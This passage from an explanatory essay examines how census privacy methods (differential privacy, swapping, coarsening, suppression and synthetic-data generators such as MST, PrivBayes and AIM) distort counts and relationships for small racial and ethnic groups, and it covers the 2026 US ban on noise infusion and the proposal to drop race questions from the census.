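The Bureau tuned the system so that the largest racial or ethnic group's share of an area's population would be within 5 percentage points of the enumerated share at least 95% of the time. With the final settings, towns and similar areas, including those on tribal land, met this target if they had at least about 200 residents. On a reservation where most people are American Indian, the target limits error in the figure that matters most to the tribe, the American Indian share of the population. It does not limit error in that share in a city where American Indians are a small minority.

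### Predicting race from the protected data

One of the tests in the 2021 paper resembles the use of synthetic data to train a classifier. In voting-rights cases, experts often guess voters' race from their names and the racial make-up of their block. Kenny and colleagues made such guesses for North Carolina voters who had stated their race when they registered. They used first the published 2010 census and then the output of TopDown at the final settings.

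| Error, using full names | Published 2010 data | TopDown, final settings |
|---|---|---|
| All voters misclassified | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Black voters missed | 20.4% | 20.7% |
| Hispanic voters missed | 25.2% | 24.1% |
| Asian voters missed | 22.8% | 23.8% |
| Voters wrongly labelled "other", as a share of all given that label | 35.6% | 45.0% |

Accuracy hardly changed overall or for the three larger minorities. It clearly fell for the residual category, which covers American Indians and everyone else outside the four main groups. The share of wrong labels there rose by more than nine percentage points, which would fit with TopDown placing invented members of very small groups in blocks that have none. This method gets much of its information from names, so a classifier that relied on the census counts alone might lose more accuracy.

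In the East Ramapo school district in New York, the protected data led the prediction method to overestimate the number of white voters, and simulated plans showed too few wards with a non-white majority.

The team thought it significant that race remained so easy to predict, because the Bureau had adopted differential privacy partly after an experiment revealed the race of 17% of respondents. Experts on privacy and cryptography replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) that this reasoning was a common but serious mistake. Differential privacy does not prevent such guesses, because a voter's surname and neighbourhood would suggest her race even if she had never returned a census form.

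### The raw noisy counts compared with the finished file

For two years outsiders could see only the finished counts. In April 2023, after a lawsuit, the Bureau released the noisy counts from the first stage, known as the noisy measurement file. This let Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, estimate the errors in counts by race without access to the confidential records. Their method relies on the noise averaging zero. The difference between the finished count and the noisy count in a single block is of little use on its own, but averaging over thousands of blocks cancels the noise and leaves the bias of the finished counts. The team applied this method to the 2010 census, using two independent runs of TopDown at the final settings and the original swapped data.

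The noisy counts were far less accurate than the finished ones. The average error in a block's total population was 39.1 people before post-processing and 4.9 after, and the median inhabited block had only 23 residents. Post-processing introduces bias, but it removes much more error than it adds because it uses information missing from the noisy counts, namely that no block can have a negative population and that block populations must add up to their block group's total.

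Counts of Hispanic and multiracial people were especially inaccurate in the noisy file. The Bureau counts Hispanic ethnicity separately from race and gave that question little of the privacy budget. By the formula above, the noise in the direct count of Hispanic residents in a block has a standard deviation of about 89. The file has no single count of multiracial people, so an analyst has to add up noisy counts for 57 combinations of races. Post-processing removed most of this error too, although Hispanic counts remained less accurate than others.

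The finished data were about as accurate as the swapped data for nearly every group and type of area. A typical error in a block's count for one race was about 3 people with either method. Average bias in the counts by race was close to zero. In the largest towns and cities, TopDown was less biased than swapping, which had overcounted white residents and undercounted Hispanic, Black and Asian ones. Swapping was better for total population, where it made no errors. TopDown undercounted block groups and precincts that were 30% to 70% non-white by one to three people on average. These comparisons are somewhat uncertain because noise in the noisy file also affects the estimates of error. Larger biases in particular places can also occur even when the average is near zero.

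Much of the error would also recur if the Bureau ran TopDown again. Errors in the total population of block groups had a correlation of 0.62 between the two runs, so nearly 40% of their variance was systematic. Averaging many synthetic versions of the same census would remove only the random part.

### Privacy error and other census error

Censuses miss some people and count others twice or in the wrong place. Kenny and colleagues compared the error added for privacy with the Bureau's estimates of these mistakes. In an average block, omissions and erroneous inclusions cause an error of about 5.5 people, and other mistakes, such as placing a home in the wrong block, cause an error of about 1.5. TopDown's error of 4.9 people is similar in size, and the team estimates that this error raises the variance of block populations by about 75%.

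In larger areas the privacy error becomes negligible. Abowd and colleagues put it at 1.75 people for the average county, compared with 964 from omissions and erroneous inclusions. Those larger errors also differ between groups. By the Bureau's estimate, the 2020 census missed 3.3% of the Black population and 5% of the Hispanic population. If the 5% rate held in a county with 20,000 Hispanic residents, the census would have missed 1,000 of them, while the final privacy settings would typically change the count by about 10.

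But for a group with three members in a block, the privacy error is larger than the ordinary census error. Ordinary errors tend to be small in small blocks. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, omissions and erroneous inclusions produce an error of about 0.4 people. The privacy error hardly depends on block size, so it can still be 3 people in a small block, which is enough to reduce the group's count to zero or double it.

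## What swapping, coarsening and suppression do to small groups

Agencies that use neither noise nor synthetic data still rarely publish exact figures for small groups. US law requires the Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential, so without those methods it must protect small counts by other means, such as exchanging records between places (swapping), publishing less detail (coarsening) or withholding figures (suppression). These methods also affect small groups more than large ones. Comparing them with noise and synthetic data became urgent in June 2026, when the US government banned noise from the Bureau's statistics.

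### How swapping works

In the 2010 census, the Census Bureau was more likely to swap a household if it was in a small block or was the only one of its race there. An American Indian family of two adults and a child living among white households would therefore have been a prime candidate. To make a swap, the Bureau found a household in another block with the same number of adults and children and exchanged the two households' locations in its file. It then made its tables from the altered file.

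The other family is probably white, because most families are. The tables then show no American Indians in the first block and three in the second, where there may actually be none. The total population of each block stays exact, and so does the town's count of American Indians if both blocks are in the same town.

The Bureau has never published its exact swapping rules or its swap rate, the share of records it exchanged, because this information could help an attacker identify people. Users therefore could not work out how large the errors were. With differential privacy, they can at least calculate the likely size of the noise, because its distribution is public.

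### Where swapping causes the most error

Christ, Radway and Bellovin (2022), in *Differential Privacy and Swapping*, derived a formula for a simple kind of swapping. Let α be a group's share of a block, β its share of the wider area and κ the swap rate. Each resident's record stays in place with probability 1 − κ. Otherwise a record drawn at random from the wider area replaces it, and that record belongs to the group with probability β. The group's average share after swapping is then

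α(1 − κ) + κβ = α + κ(β − α),

so it moves by κ × |β − α|. Suppose a state is 5% Asian and the swap rate is 10%. A block that is 60% Asian would come out at 54.5% on average, and a block with no Asian residents at 0.5%. Swapping thus shrinks a minority where its members live together and adds people to it elsewhere, much as TopDown's fitting step does.

The paper presents this quantity as the expected error, but the proof gives only the bias, which is the change in the average. In this state, the count for a block of 100 people with five Asian residents would have no bias, but in any one release it would still typically be off by about one person.

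According to a second theorem, the probability that a community contains a given number of people whose combination of attributes is unique falls exponentially as the community grows. An agency that swaps unique records first will therefore alter a larger share of the records in small communities.

Testing this required true records, which the government keeps closed for 72 years, so the researchers built artificial communities of 600 to 1,500 people from published data on nine counties and treated these as the true records. They swapped between 1% and 100% of the records, unique ones first, with those of random or similar people from the same state. For comparison, they added differential privacy noise to counts by age, ethnicity, race and household size.

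Swapping was less accurate in diverse communities than in uniform ones, while the accuracy of the noisy counts hardly depended on diversity. The researchers also counted the racial and ethnic groups that lost at least a quarter of their members. In a community modelled on Cibola County, New Mexico, a substantial number of groups had losses that large at any swap rate above 20%. With noise, the number of such groups was close to zero once epsilon reached about 5.5.

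They then simulated an attacker who knows everyone's age, race and household size and wants to learn who is Hispanic. In the community modelled on Washington County, Vermont, 38 of the 1,090 residents belonged to small racial or ethnic groups. Without any swapping, the attacker could identify about 4% of all residents but 30% to 80% of those 38, depending on how finely the data grouped ages. In diverse Alameda County, California, the researchers had to swap at least a fifth of the records to bring the share of identifiable residents below 0.5%. At those rates, the swapped data represented minorities less accurately than the noisy data did at nearly every epsilon between 2 and 10, the range the researchers considered reasonable.

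The comparison is slightly uneven. The attack needs individual records, so the team could not run it on the noisy counts. They also did not establish which epsilon protects people as well as a given swap rate. Their version of differential privacy leaves out TopDown's fitting step, which made the real census counts too low in diverse areas. On the actual 2010 census, as described above, TopDown and swapping were about equally accurate for most groups. The privacy result seems more robust to me than the accuracy result, because exchanging unusual people for similar ones leaves unusual records in the file.

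Neither swapping nor adding noise worked for more detailed data. When each person had 15 attributes, at least 15% of residents in the Cibola community remained identifiable even after the team swapped every record. If the team had instead added noise to every possible combination of the 15 attributes at an epsilon of 4, the count for each racial and ethnic group would have had a standard deviation of almost 10,000 by the paper's variance formula, in a community of about a thousand people.

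### The reconstruction experiment

The Bureau published so many tables from the 2010 census that an outsider could try to work backwards from them to individual records. Suppose the tables for one block show two Black residents, one aged 20 to 24 and one aged 35 to 39, with a median age of 30. For two people the median is the average, so their ages add up to 60 and must be 21 and 39, 22 and 38, 23 and 37, or 24 and 36. If another table shows one Black resident aged exactly 21, the other must be 39.

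The Bureau's researchers did this by computer for the whole country, with the 46% exact-match rate mentioned earlier. The reconstructed records had no names, so the researchers linked them to commercial datasets that included names. Where a link was correct, an attacker would learn a named person's race and ethnicity. *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), by CCF, a health policy centre at Georgetown University, puts the number of people exposed this way at more than 52 million, about 17% of the population. The Bureau estimated that an attacker with an accurate list of names could expose 179 million people, or 58%.

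Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records. In the example, an attacker without the last table would have four candidate pairs and no way to choose between them. The Bureau could tell which of its matches were correct only because it held the real records.

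This objection fails wherever the tables allow only one solution, which an attacker can check by having a computer search for a second. The dispute is therefore partly about how many blocks have one solution or several nearly identical ones. Researchers can compute that number, and others can check their work. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) has a public replication archive, and Bureau policy let journal referees verify the calculations on confidential data.

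The national percentages are also a poor guide to the risk for small groups. In a block that is 95% white, someone who guesses that every resident is white will be right 95% of the time without reconstructing anything. That guess will be wrong about every minority resident, so a correct reconstruction reveals the most about them.

More swapping would have helped only partly. Christ and colleagues cite a Bureau analysis in which about 13% of the population remained identifiable even with half of all households swapped.

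### How coarsening and suppression hide a group

The invented town below has two neighbourhoods. An agency wants to protect the three American Indian residents of North.

| Area | White | Black | Asian | American Indian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 412 | 61 | 24 | 3 | 500 |
| South | 355 | 88 | 40 | 17 | 500 |
| Whole town | 767 | 149 | 64 | 20 | 1,000 |

If the agency withholds only the 3, anyone can recover it by subtracting the other groups from North's total, which gives 500 − 412 − 61 − 24 = 3. Withholding the 24 as well prevents this, but readers can still get the 3 from the American Indian column, since 20 − 17 = 3. To prevent both calculations, the agency has to withhold the Asian and American Indian counts in both neighbourhoods, including three larger counts that were safe to publish on their own. Readers can then work out only that North has between 0 and 20 American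 Indian residents.

The agency could instead combine the two groups as "other", with 27 people in North and 57 in South. If it still publishes the town's totals for each group, readers know exactly as much as they did from the suppressed table. If it combines the groups in the totals too, it no longer publishes any separate figures for American Indians.

Combining groups can also produce misleading rates. In the hypothetical hospital, 30% of the 200 minority-language speakers have diabetes. Suppose the hospital merges them with 600 speakers of other small languages, of whom 10% have diabetes. The published rate for "other languages" would be 15%, half the true rate for the first group. This is an approximation error, so including more patients would not reduce it, and a classifier trained on the merged category could not learn the difference between the languages. Privacy noise at an epsilon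 of 1 would have changed the first group's rate by only about half a percentage point.

Rounding errors can accumulate when small counts are added together. Rounding to the nearest ten produces errors with a standard deviation of about 2.9 when counts are spread out evenly, close to the 3.2 for TopDown's noise on a detailed block count. But it turns every count from 1 to 4 into zero, so if a group has three members in each of 100 blocks, the rounded counts add up to 0 instead of 300. With unbiased noise of TopDown's size, the sum would typically be within about 32 of the true figure, although TopDown's fitting step would add some bias. The agency can avoid the problem by rounding the total separately, but only if it knows in advance that someone will need it.

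An advantage of coarsening and suppression over the other methods is that they are visible to users. Users can see that a count is missing or ends in zero, but an invented resident in a synthetic file looks like any other.

### The 2026 ban on noise

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26) took effect on June 4, 2026. It prohibits the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using noise infusion, which it defines as adding random values to certain entries in a dataset, in any of their statistical products. The order makes coarsening the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would largely defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness.

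Swapping does not obviously fit this definition, because it moves real values around without adding random ones. An archived Department of Commerce standard lists swapping, synthetic data and noise infusion as separate techniques. But the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* counts both swapping and synthetic data as noise infusion. According to Data Foundation's *Accuracy Access and Confidentiality*, the Bureau's deputy director, Michael Lachanski, defended this reading by pointing to the academic literature of the last 20 years.

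The Bureau may still use synthetic data to fill in missing answers, model small areas, run simulations and develop code. It may not use them as the final protection for a published product, for instance by replacing sensitive answers in a survey file with artificial ones. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that some research products remain exempt, including a synthetic version of a national income survey.

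*How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) summarises a panel discussion with Bureau leaders on August 2. Random rounding remains permissible because it leaves the underlying records intact. An agency could round a count of 3 up to 10 with 30% probability and down to 0 otherwise, so that the rounded count is right on average. Over the 100 blocks in the example above, the sum would typically be off by about 46, compared with 32 for the noise. The Bureau is therefore allowed to use a random method that is less accurate in this case than the noise it has to give up.

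### Delayed surveys and the next census

The order first disrupted the American Community Survey, a yearly survey covering language, education, income and housing. On August 4, 2026, the Census Bureau announced that it was delaying the 2025 results indefinitely. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, told the Commerce Secretary that the delay was a direct result of the order. The Bureau published the one-year estimates on October 29. These cover only areas with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a supplementary set, according to a Census Bureau bulletin (2026).

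Smaller places depend on estimates that pool five years of answers. On December 4, the Census Bureau said it was working toward releasing the 2021–2025 estimates in January 2027. They will combine four years of data protected by the old methods with one year protected by the new ones. The first five-year file entirely without noise will cover 2025–2029.

The Bureau had planned the 2030 census assuming it could use noise. Its leaders pointed out that it last published redistricting data without noise in 1980, in a file that had less detail on race, no count of people old enough to vote, and figures for individual blocks only in some areas. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, who led its adoption of differential privacy, told NPR that most mapmakers would probably find purely coarsened data unusable (Michigan Public, *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*).

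### The arguments over the ban

The government's main argument is that noise led to concerns that the Bureau's statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. The Bureau says the order makes accurate information the top priority. Commerce Department spokesperson Kristen Eichamer told NPR that indiscriminate noise, even where no law required it, had undermined confidence in the department's products. At the August panel, officials added that noise changes published figures in ways that are hard to explain to users, and that the White House budget office had repeatedly raised concerns about it. They argued that how to handle the trade-off between detail, accuracy and confidentiality is a policy question, not a technical one. Acting director George Cook said the Bureau's interpretation of the confidentiality law had not changed, which implies that it will give up detail before privacy.

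TopDown adds residents who don't exist and is biased against mixed neighbourhoods. These errors give this argument some support, because nobody can see them by looking at the finished file.

Critics expect the order to leave the public with less privacy, less usable data or both. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026) argues that modern methods often produce more accurate data than rounding does. Beth Jarosz, the association's vice president, told NPR that the Bureau might no longer be able to publish data for counties with only a couple of hundred people. Critics also object that the department made the decision without the usual public comment and expert review. They say that even if prioritizing accuracy is a policy matter, how best to achieve it is a technical question. According to Jarosz and colleagues, officials on the panel offered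 anecdotes but no systematic evidence, and Eichamer did not respond when NPR asked for examples of indiscriminate noise.

Georgetown CCF concludes that one goal of the ban is to help identify noncitizens. It infers this from a complaint by the Center for Renewing America, an outside group founded by White House budget director Russell Vought, that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status. The text of the order does not mention citizenship.

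The critics have the better case on small groups. The order may well make the remaining published figures more accurate, but that doesn't help a county whose figures are no longer published. The Bureau acknowledges that coarsening and suppression can reduce detail, especially for small areas and population groups. Nobody yet knows how much detail will disappear. In mid-2027 the Bureau plans to release test data for the 2030 census, including a simulated version of the confidential file, so that outsiders can compare the protected figures with unprotected ones.

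### The proposal to stop asking about race

In August 2026, Talking Points Memo's *A New Draft Rule for the Census Seeks Sweeping Changes* (2026) revealed a draft rule that would stop the census from collecting race and ethnicity data. The Census Bureau (2026) formally proposed such a rule for the 2030 census on September 10. A separate part of the proposal would exclude undocumented immigrants and most other noncitizens without permanent residence from the count.

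The Bureau argues on constitutional grounds that the census exists to count the population for dividing seats in Congress, and that this count should be "colorblind" and not distorted by questions about immaterial characteristics such as race. It also expects the rule to protect the core data and promote efficiency. According to Georgetown CCF, the Bureau also cites the sensitivity of demographic information, the lawsuits over differential privacy and an April 2026 Supreme Court decision that made it harder to challenge electoral maps under the Voting Rights Act. Jarosz and colleagues report that the ban on noise also appears as a justification in leaked planning documents.

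Critics note that every census since 1790 has asked about race. Georgetown CCF warns that without these answers it would be harder to detect inequality between groups in voting districts, employment and health. *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026), from the Insights Association, a trade group for market researchers, predicts significant costs for the many industries that rely on the figures. If the Bureau stopped collecting race data to protect the privacy of small racial groups, it would rule out even the restricted research that coarsening and suppression still allow.

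The comment period ended on October 13. On November 10, Federal News Network's *Researchers and census advocates are raising concerns about proposed changes* (2026) still described the changes as proposed.

The 2027 American Community Survey is due to keep its race questions but use the 1997 categories. In May 2026 the Census Bureau postponed a revision that would have added a Middle Eastern or North African category. The revision was partly a response to the growing number of people, particularly Hispanic and Middle Eastern respondents, who choose "Some Other Race".

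## Relationships that a generator of synthetic records leaves out

When Donald Rubin proposed synthetic data in 1993, he treated everyone outside the survey sample as a person whose answers are missing. The agency running the survey fits a model to the real answers, uses it to fill in the missing ones several times, and releases samples from the resulting artificial populations. In the same year, Roderick Little proposed keeping most of each real record and replacing only some columns, such as sensitive answers or identifying details. The National Academies' *A Roadmap for Disclosure Avoidance* (2024) describes a later variant that replaces values only for the people an intruder could identify most easily. Members of small groups tend to have rare records, so they would probably receive a disproportionate share of the artificial values.

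An analysis of synthetic records can recover only relationships that the generating model contained. If the model predicts income from education alone, synthetic people with the same education will have the same spread of incomes whatever their ethnicity. Any real income difference between ethnic groups with the same education disappears, and generating more records doesn't bring it back. According to the National Academies, the generating model therefore has to include, as a special case, every model that an analyst may later run. Conclusions can be invalid if the generating model is narrower than the analyst's, while a broader one gives valid conclusions that may be less precise.

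### The SIPP Synthetic Beta

The Census Bureau's best-known file of this kind is the SIPP Synthetic Beta, which appears to be the synthetic income survey exempt from the 2026 ban on noise. It is based on the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), which asks households about earnings and benefits. The Bureau linked the answers of about 783,000 people to tax and Social Security records. It could not publish the combined file because of confidentiality, so it generates a synthetic version one variable at a time, predicting each from the variables already generated. It produces four such versions so that users can see how much their results vary between them.

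In *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned*, Bureau researchers Stanley and Totty (2024) calculated more than 500 statistics from both the synthetic and the confidential data. The synthetic data reproduced simple figures for the main demographic groups well. Median earnings were practically the same in both files, and the wage gap between Black and white workers was about the same size, although its growth over time was less clear.

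Relationships between variables were less reliable. Regression results had the same sign in both files 79% of the time and led to the same statistical conclusion 63% of the time. When the conclusions differed, the relationship was almost always statistically significant in the real data but not in the synthetic data. Some relationships became too strong. In the tax records, people with a college degree earned 141% more than similar people who had not finished high school, but in the synthetic file the difference was 206%. Stanley and Totty estimated this for all workers together, so the comparison can't show whether the synthetic file would preserve the education premium of a small group if it differed from everyone else's.

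The synthetic file lost some relationships almost entirely. In the US, people born early in the year have historically been able to leave school with slightly less schooling, and economists use this to estimate how much a year of school adds to earnings. The synthetic file lacked the link between birth quarter and schooling, so the method failed. In the confidential data, people's chances of having any earnings after becoming disabled also depended on the outcome of their applications for disability benefits, but in the synthetic data those chances differed little between most outcomes.

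The synthetic data did preserve one very specific pattern. Men whose birth dates made them eligible for the Vietnam War draft later earned 11.4% less in the confidential data and 11.7% less in the synthetic data. It is therefore hard to guess which relationships a file has kept without seeing the confidential data. The U.S. Census Bureau does not guarantee that findings from the file are valid unless its staff have rerun the analysis on the confidential data. Stanley and Totty regard their figures as a lower bound for newer synthetic files, because modelling methods have improved since the Bureau designed this one.

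### The plan for a synthetic American Community Survey

On May 20, 2021, Rolando Rodríguez of the Census Bureau told a conference of American Community Survey users that the Bureau planned to replace the survey's public file of individual answers with a fully synthetic one within three years. The existing file is a sample of real records without names or precise locations. Researchers use it heavily because it is large enough for studying small groups.

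Steven Ruggles of the University of Minnesota objected the next day in *A Threat to the ACS from the Bureau Itself* (2021). He expected a synthetic file to keep the general relationship between income and education, but not a separate one for every subgroup. He wrote that the relationship might differ for American Indians in South Dakota or Asian Indians in Queens, and that nobody could find that out from the synthetic file. He also expected the file to lose relationships between household members, which researchers need for studying topics such as marriage between ethnic groups.

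The Bureau's own tests partly supported Ruggles. In *Challenges of Synthetic ACS microdata*, he quotes the Bureau's conclusion that its methods did not preserve all the relationships it wanted, such as the one between people's health insurance and their position in the household. He also doubted that the Bureau could check results for everyone. In the SIPP file's first seven years, only about 15 of its roughly 170 users had their results checked against the real data. Swanson (2021), in *The Fundamental Flaw Underlying Synthetic Microdata*, also called the plan a mistake.

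The Bureau responded in *What Are Synthetic Data?* that it had not yet decided. It agreed that no synthetic file could satisfy every use, but argued that models could help small communities, such as American Indians and Alaska Natives, because the survey reaches so few households in some places that its direct estimates are very uncertain. In December 2022, according to News4JAX's *Census Bureau tables controversial privacy tool for survey* (2022), the Bureau put a related plan on hold, saying that the science did not yet exist to apply differential privacy to this survey. It kept working on synthetic records, and Ruggles reported in *The shortcomings of synthetic census microdata* (2025) that officials had recently reaffirmed the effort.

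The latest results are better than critics might have expected. In *Fully Synthetic Data for the American Community Survey*, Freiman, Totty and Dajani predict each variable with a decision tree, which sorts people into ever smaller sets by their other attributes. They compared about 1,700 regression results and similar statistics. The existing public file could not produce almost 300 of them because the Bureau had removed too much detail. For the rest, the synthetic file led to the same statistical conclusion as the confidential data 90% of the time, compared with 94% for the existing public file.

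These are averages over all the analyses. The Bureau staff report no separate results for small groups, so Ruggles's objection about subgroups remains untested. The work is still a feasibility study, and the June 2026 ban on noise rules out publishing such a file.

### How generators built on marginals work

The Bureau's synthetic survey files do not use differential privacy. Many of the generators that do are built on marginals, which are tables of counts for a few attributes at a time, such as ethnicity by income. These generators work in four steps:

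1. Choose which marginals to measure. A dataset with 12 attributes has 66 possible tables of two attributes and 220 of three. All the tables a generator measures have to share the privacy budget, so it can afford only some of them. The choice depends on the real data, so it also has to be partly random.
2. Count the real records in each chosen table and add noise to the counts.
3. Fit a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every possible combination of all the attributes. Many distributions may agree with the noisy tables about equally well. The usual choice is the one that adds no pattern beyond what the tables require.
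4. Draw synthetic records from this distribution.

Counts in the synthetic data are close to those in the real data but do not match them exactly. In an invented example from *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025), a dataset with 33 white women and 13 Black men becomes a synthetic one with 35 and 10.

The third and fourth steps are post-processing, so they can't restore a relationship that is missing from the tables chosen in the first step.

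### An example with education and income

Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, of whom 500 (5%) belong to a minority. In both groups, 40% have a degree. In the majority, 60% of people with a degree have a high income, compared with 20% of those without one. In the minority, 20% have a high income whether or not they have a degree, perhaps because employers discriminate or don't recognise foreign qualifications.

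A simple generator measures just enough two-attribute tables to connect all the attributes in a tree. For three attributes, that means two tables. The strongest relationship is between income and education, so the generator measures income by education. It also measures group by income, because the minority has fewer high earners. It doesn't measure group by education, because the two groups have the same share of degrees. The table below shows the result if the generator adds no noise.

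| Group | Education | Real people | High income, real data | High income, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Degree | 3,800 | 60% | 59% |
| Majority | No degree | 5,700 | 20% | 21% |
| Minority | Degree | 200 | 20% | 39% |
| Minority | No degree | 300 | 20% | 10% |

The synthetic file is almost right for the majority. For the minority, it makes a degree appear to nearly quadruple the chance of a high income, when a degree actually makes no difference. A researcher using the file to look for discrimination against minority graduates would greatly underestimate it.

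The odds ratio shows why this has to happen. It is the odds of a high income with a degree divided by the odds without one. In the real data it is (60/40) / (20/80) = 6 for the majority and 1 for the minority. In the tree, the group affects education only through income, so all high earners have the same chance of having a degree, and so do all low earners. For any group g, the odds ratio is then

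OR(g) = [P(degree | high) × P(no degree | low)] / [P(no degree | high) × P(degree | low)].

The group doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the ratio must be the same for everyone. Here it is about 5.5, close to the majority's value because the majority supplies 95% of the records.

Measuring the third pair, group by education, would not help. If the generator matched all three two-attribute tables exactly and added no further pattern, the odds ratio would still be about 5.6 in both groups. The synthetic file would show high incomes for 36% of minority graduates and 9% of other minority members. To reproduce the minority's actual pattern, the generator needs the table of all three attributes together, or a separate model for each group.

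An overall quality score would barely reflect the problem. The tree puts about 82 people from each group in the wrong category. These errors affect 16% of the minority, but less than 1% of the majority and under 2% of the whole town.

### What MST, PrivBayes and AIM can express

MST uses a tree like the one in the example, so it measures only single attributes and some pairs. It therefore can't represent the minority's different relationship between education and income, and the resulting error is entirely approximation error.

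PrivBayes orders the attributes and lets each depend on several earlier ones. If income depends on both group and education, the model can store a separate income rate for each of the four combinations, which is enough for the example. But PrivBayes limits the number of possible value combinations for an attribute and those it depends on, in proportion to epsilon. Stronger privacy, meaning a smaller epsilon, therefore requires a simpler model, which adds approximation error on top of the extra noise.

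AIM starts from a list of marginals that its user wants to preserve, such as all tables of three attributes. It measures one table per round, and is more likely to pick a table where its current model is far from the real counts, after allowing for the noise that measuring the table would add. It can capture the relationship in the example if it picks the table of group by education by income. *AIM* (2022) reports that in its own tests, the method's average error was 1.6 times smaller than the next best method's.

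That error measure adds up the differences between real and synthetic counts over all the tables and divides by the total number of records, so mistakes about a small group barely affect it. The rule for choosing tables can also exclude relationships in small groups. In the example, leaving out the three-way table produces errors in its eight cells that sum to about 330 people. Measuring it with Laplace noise at an epsilon of 0.1 would add an error of only about 80, so the table is worth measuring. If the minority had 50 members instead of 500, the errors from leaving the table out would sum to only about 34. This is less than the error from the noise, so a generator following this rule would tend to leave the table out.

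### Experiments with artificial groups

Andrey and colleagues, whose definition of disparate impact appeared earlier, tested these generators on artificial data in which they knew the true pattern. Each dataset had 40,000 records with six yes-or-no attributes, one of which was the group. The researchers measured how far each group's synthetic records were from its real ones with the total variation distance,

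TVD = ½ × Σ |real share − synthetic share|,

summed over all combinations of attributes. It gives the share of people who would have to change category to make the two distributions match, like the 16% in the town. They repeated the test with ten random sets of probabilities in each of four settings:

- In the base setting, the groups were of equal size and about equally complicated.
- With fewer samples, one group made up only 10% of the records.
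- With higher complexity, the groups were of equal size, but in one of them an attribute depended on three others instead of at most two.
- With a double disadvantage, the more complicated group was also the 10% minority.

Every generator represented the group with fewer samples less accurately than the other group, even without privacy noise. This was also true of PrivBayes at an epsilon of 100, although its data were nearly perfect and the gap was always below one percentage point.

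A group's complexity mattered separately from its size. MST rarely favoured either group in the base setting, but almost always favoured the simpler one when the other became more complicated. Generators too simple for the complicated group did worst when that group was also small. AIM without noise treated equally large groups about equally, even when one was more complicated. When the complicated group was also small, the gap between the groups was larger than size alone had caused. The researchers suspect that AIM then selected tables that suited the majority.

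Privacy noise widened the gap for AIM and PrivBayes when the groups differed in size. At an epsilon of 1, AIM also did worse for the more complicated group when both groups were the same size, probably because the noise led it to choose the wrong tables. Noise had no visible effect on MST because MST's approximation error was much larger. AIM can stop before measuring all its planned tables. It did so in these tests at epsilons of 10 and 100, so its data was worse with these larger privacy budgets than at an epsilon of 1.

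### A separate model for each group

Andrey and colleagues also tried fitting the generator to each group separately. Their procedure uses 1% of epsilon for a noisy count of each group and the other 99% for the generators. Each person belongs to only one group, so every group's generator can use the full 99%. The procedure then draws synthetic people from each generator according to the noisy counts and combines them.

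With a separate model for each group, even a tree would capture how education relates to income among the town's minority, because it would measure the minority's own table of education by income. But each model learns only from its own group's records, so the minority's model has to learn even the patterns that everyone shares from 500 people, with noise as large as the majority's model receives for 9,500.

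On the artificial data, separate models usually reduced the gap between groups. They also removed the extra harm to groups that were both small and complicated, leaving only the harm from being small. With strong privacy, however, the data became less accurate overall, and the minority was at a clear disadvantage.

### Results on real survey records

The team then used nearly 490,000 American Community Survey records of Black and white people from the five most populous states. There were about ten times as many white people as Black people. The table shows the average TVD, in per cent, for tables of two attributes. Lower numbers are better. Results for women were similar.

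| Generator | Epsilon | White men, one model | Black men, one model | White men, separate models | Black men, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST | 1 | 7.9 | 16.3 | 5.6 | 16.4 |
| MST | 10 | 7.6 | 16.1 | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| MST | 100 | 7.6 | 16.0 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| PrivBayes | 1 | 5.7 | 16.1 | 5.6 | 10.8 |
| PrivBayes | 10 | 5.3 | 14.1 | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| PrivBayes | 100 | 3.9 | 14.3 | 3.2 | 6.9 |
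| AIM | 1 | 2.9 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 8.1 |
| AIM | 10 | 2.0 | 8.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| AIM | 100 | 2.7 | 11.0 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

With one model for everyone, the error was at least twice as large for Black men as for white men in every row. Weaker privacy hardly reduced the error for Black men. MST's was 16.3% at an epsilon of 1 and 16.0% with no noise at all, and AIM's was higher without noise, at 12.0%, than at an epsilon of 1. Most of the error must therefore come from the structure of the models.

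Even the distributions of single attributes were wrong with MST and no noise, by an average of 9.2% among Black men and 3.0% among white men. A tree for 12 attributes has only 11 links, so most attributes have no direct connection to race. Their synthetic values among Black people end up closer to those of the whole population, which is mostly white. The same thing happens in the town, where 34% of the minority have degrees in the synthetic file, instead of 40%.

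Separate models cut the error for Black men by about half or more at epsilons of 10 and 100. At an epsilon of 1, the results were mixed. Andrey and colleagues conclude that separate models do worse than a single model at that level, but in their figures for Black people, this is true mainly of AIM and MST, in tables of three or four attributes. PrivBayes still did better with separate models. The team also trained classifiers on the synthetic records, and the groups' losses did not always follow these distances.

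The Black groups in this study had roughly 20,000 people each, so they were small only relative to the other groups. Noise would distort the count of the 200 minority-language speakers in the hypothetical hospital much more. If the group sizes get 1% of a privacy budget of epsilon 1, the noise added to each size has a standard deviation of 141 people, which is less than 1% of 20,000 but 71% of 200. The hospital could reduce this noise by using more of its budget on group sizes, but that would leave less for everything else.

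### NIST's tests on diverse communities

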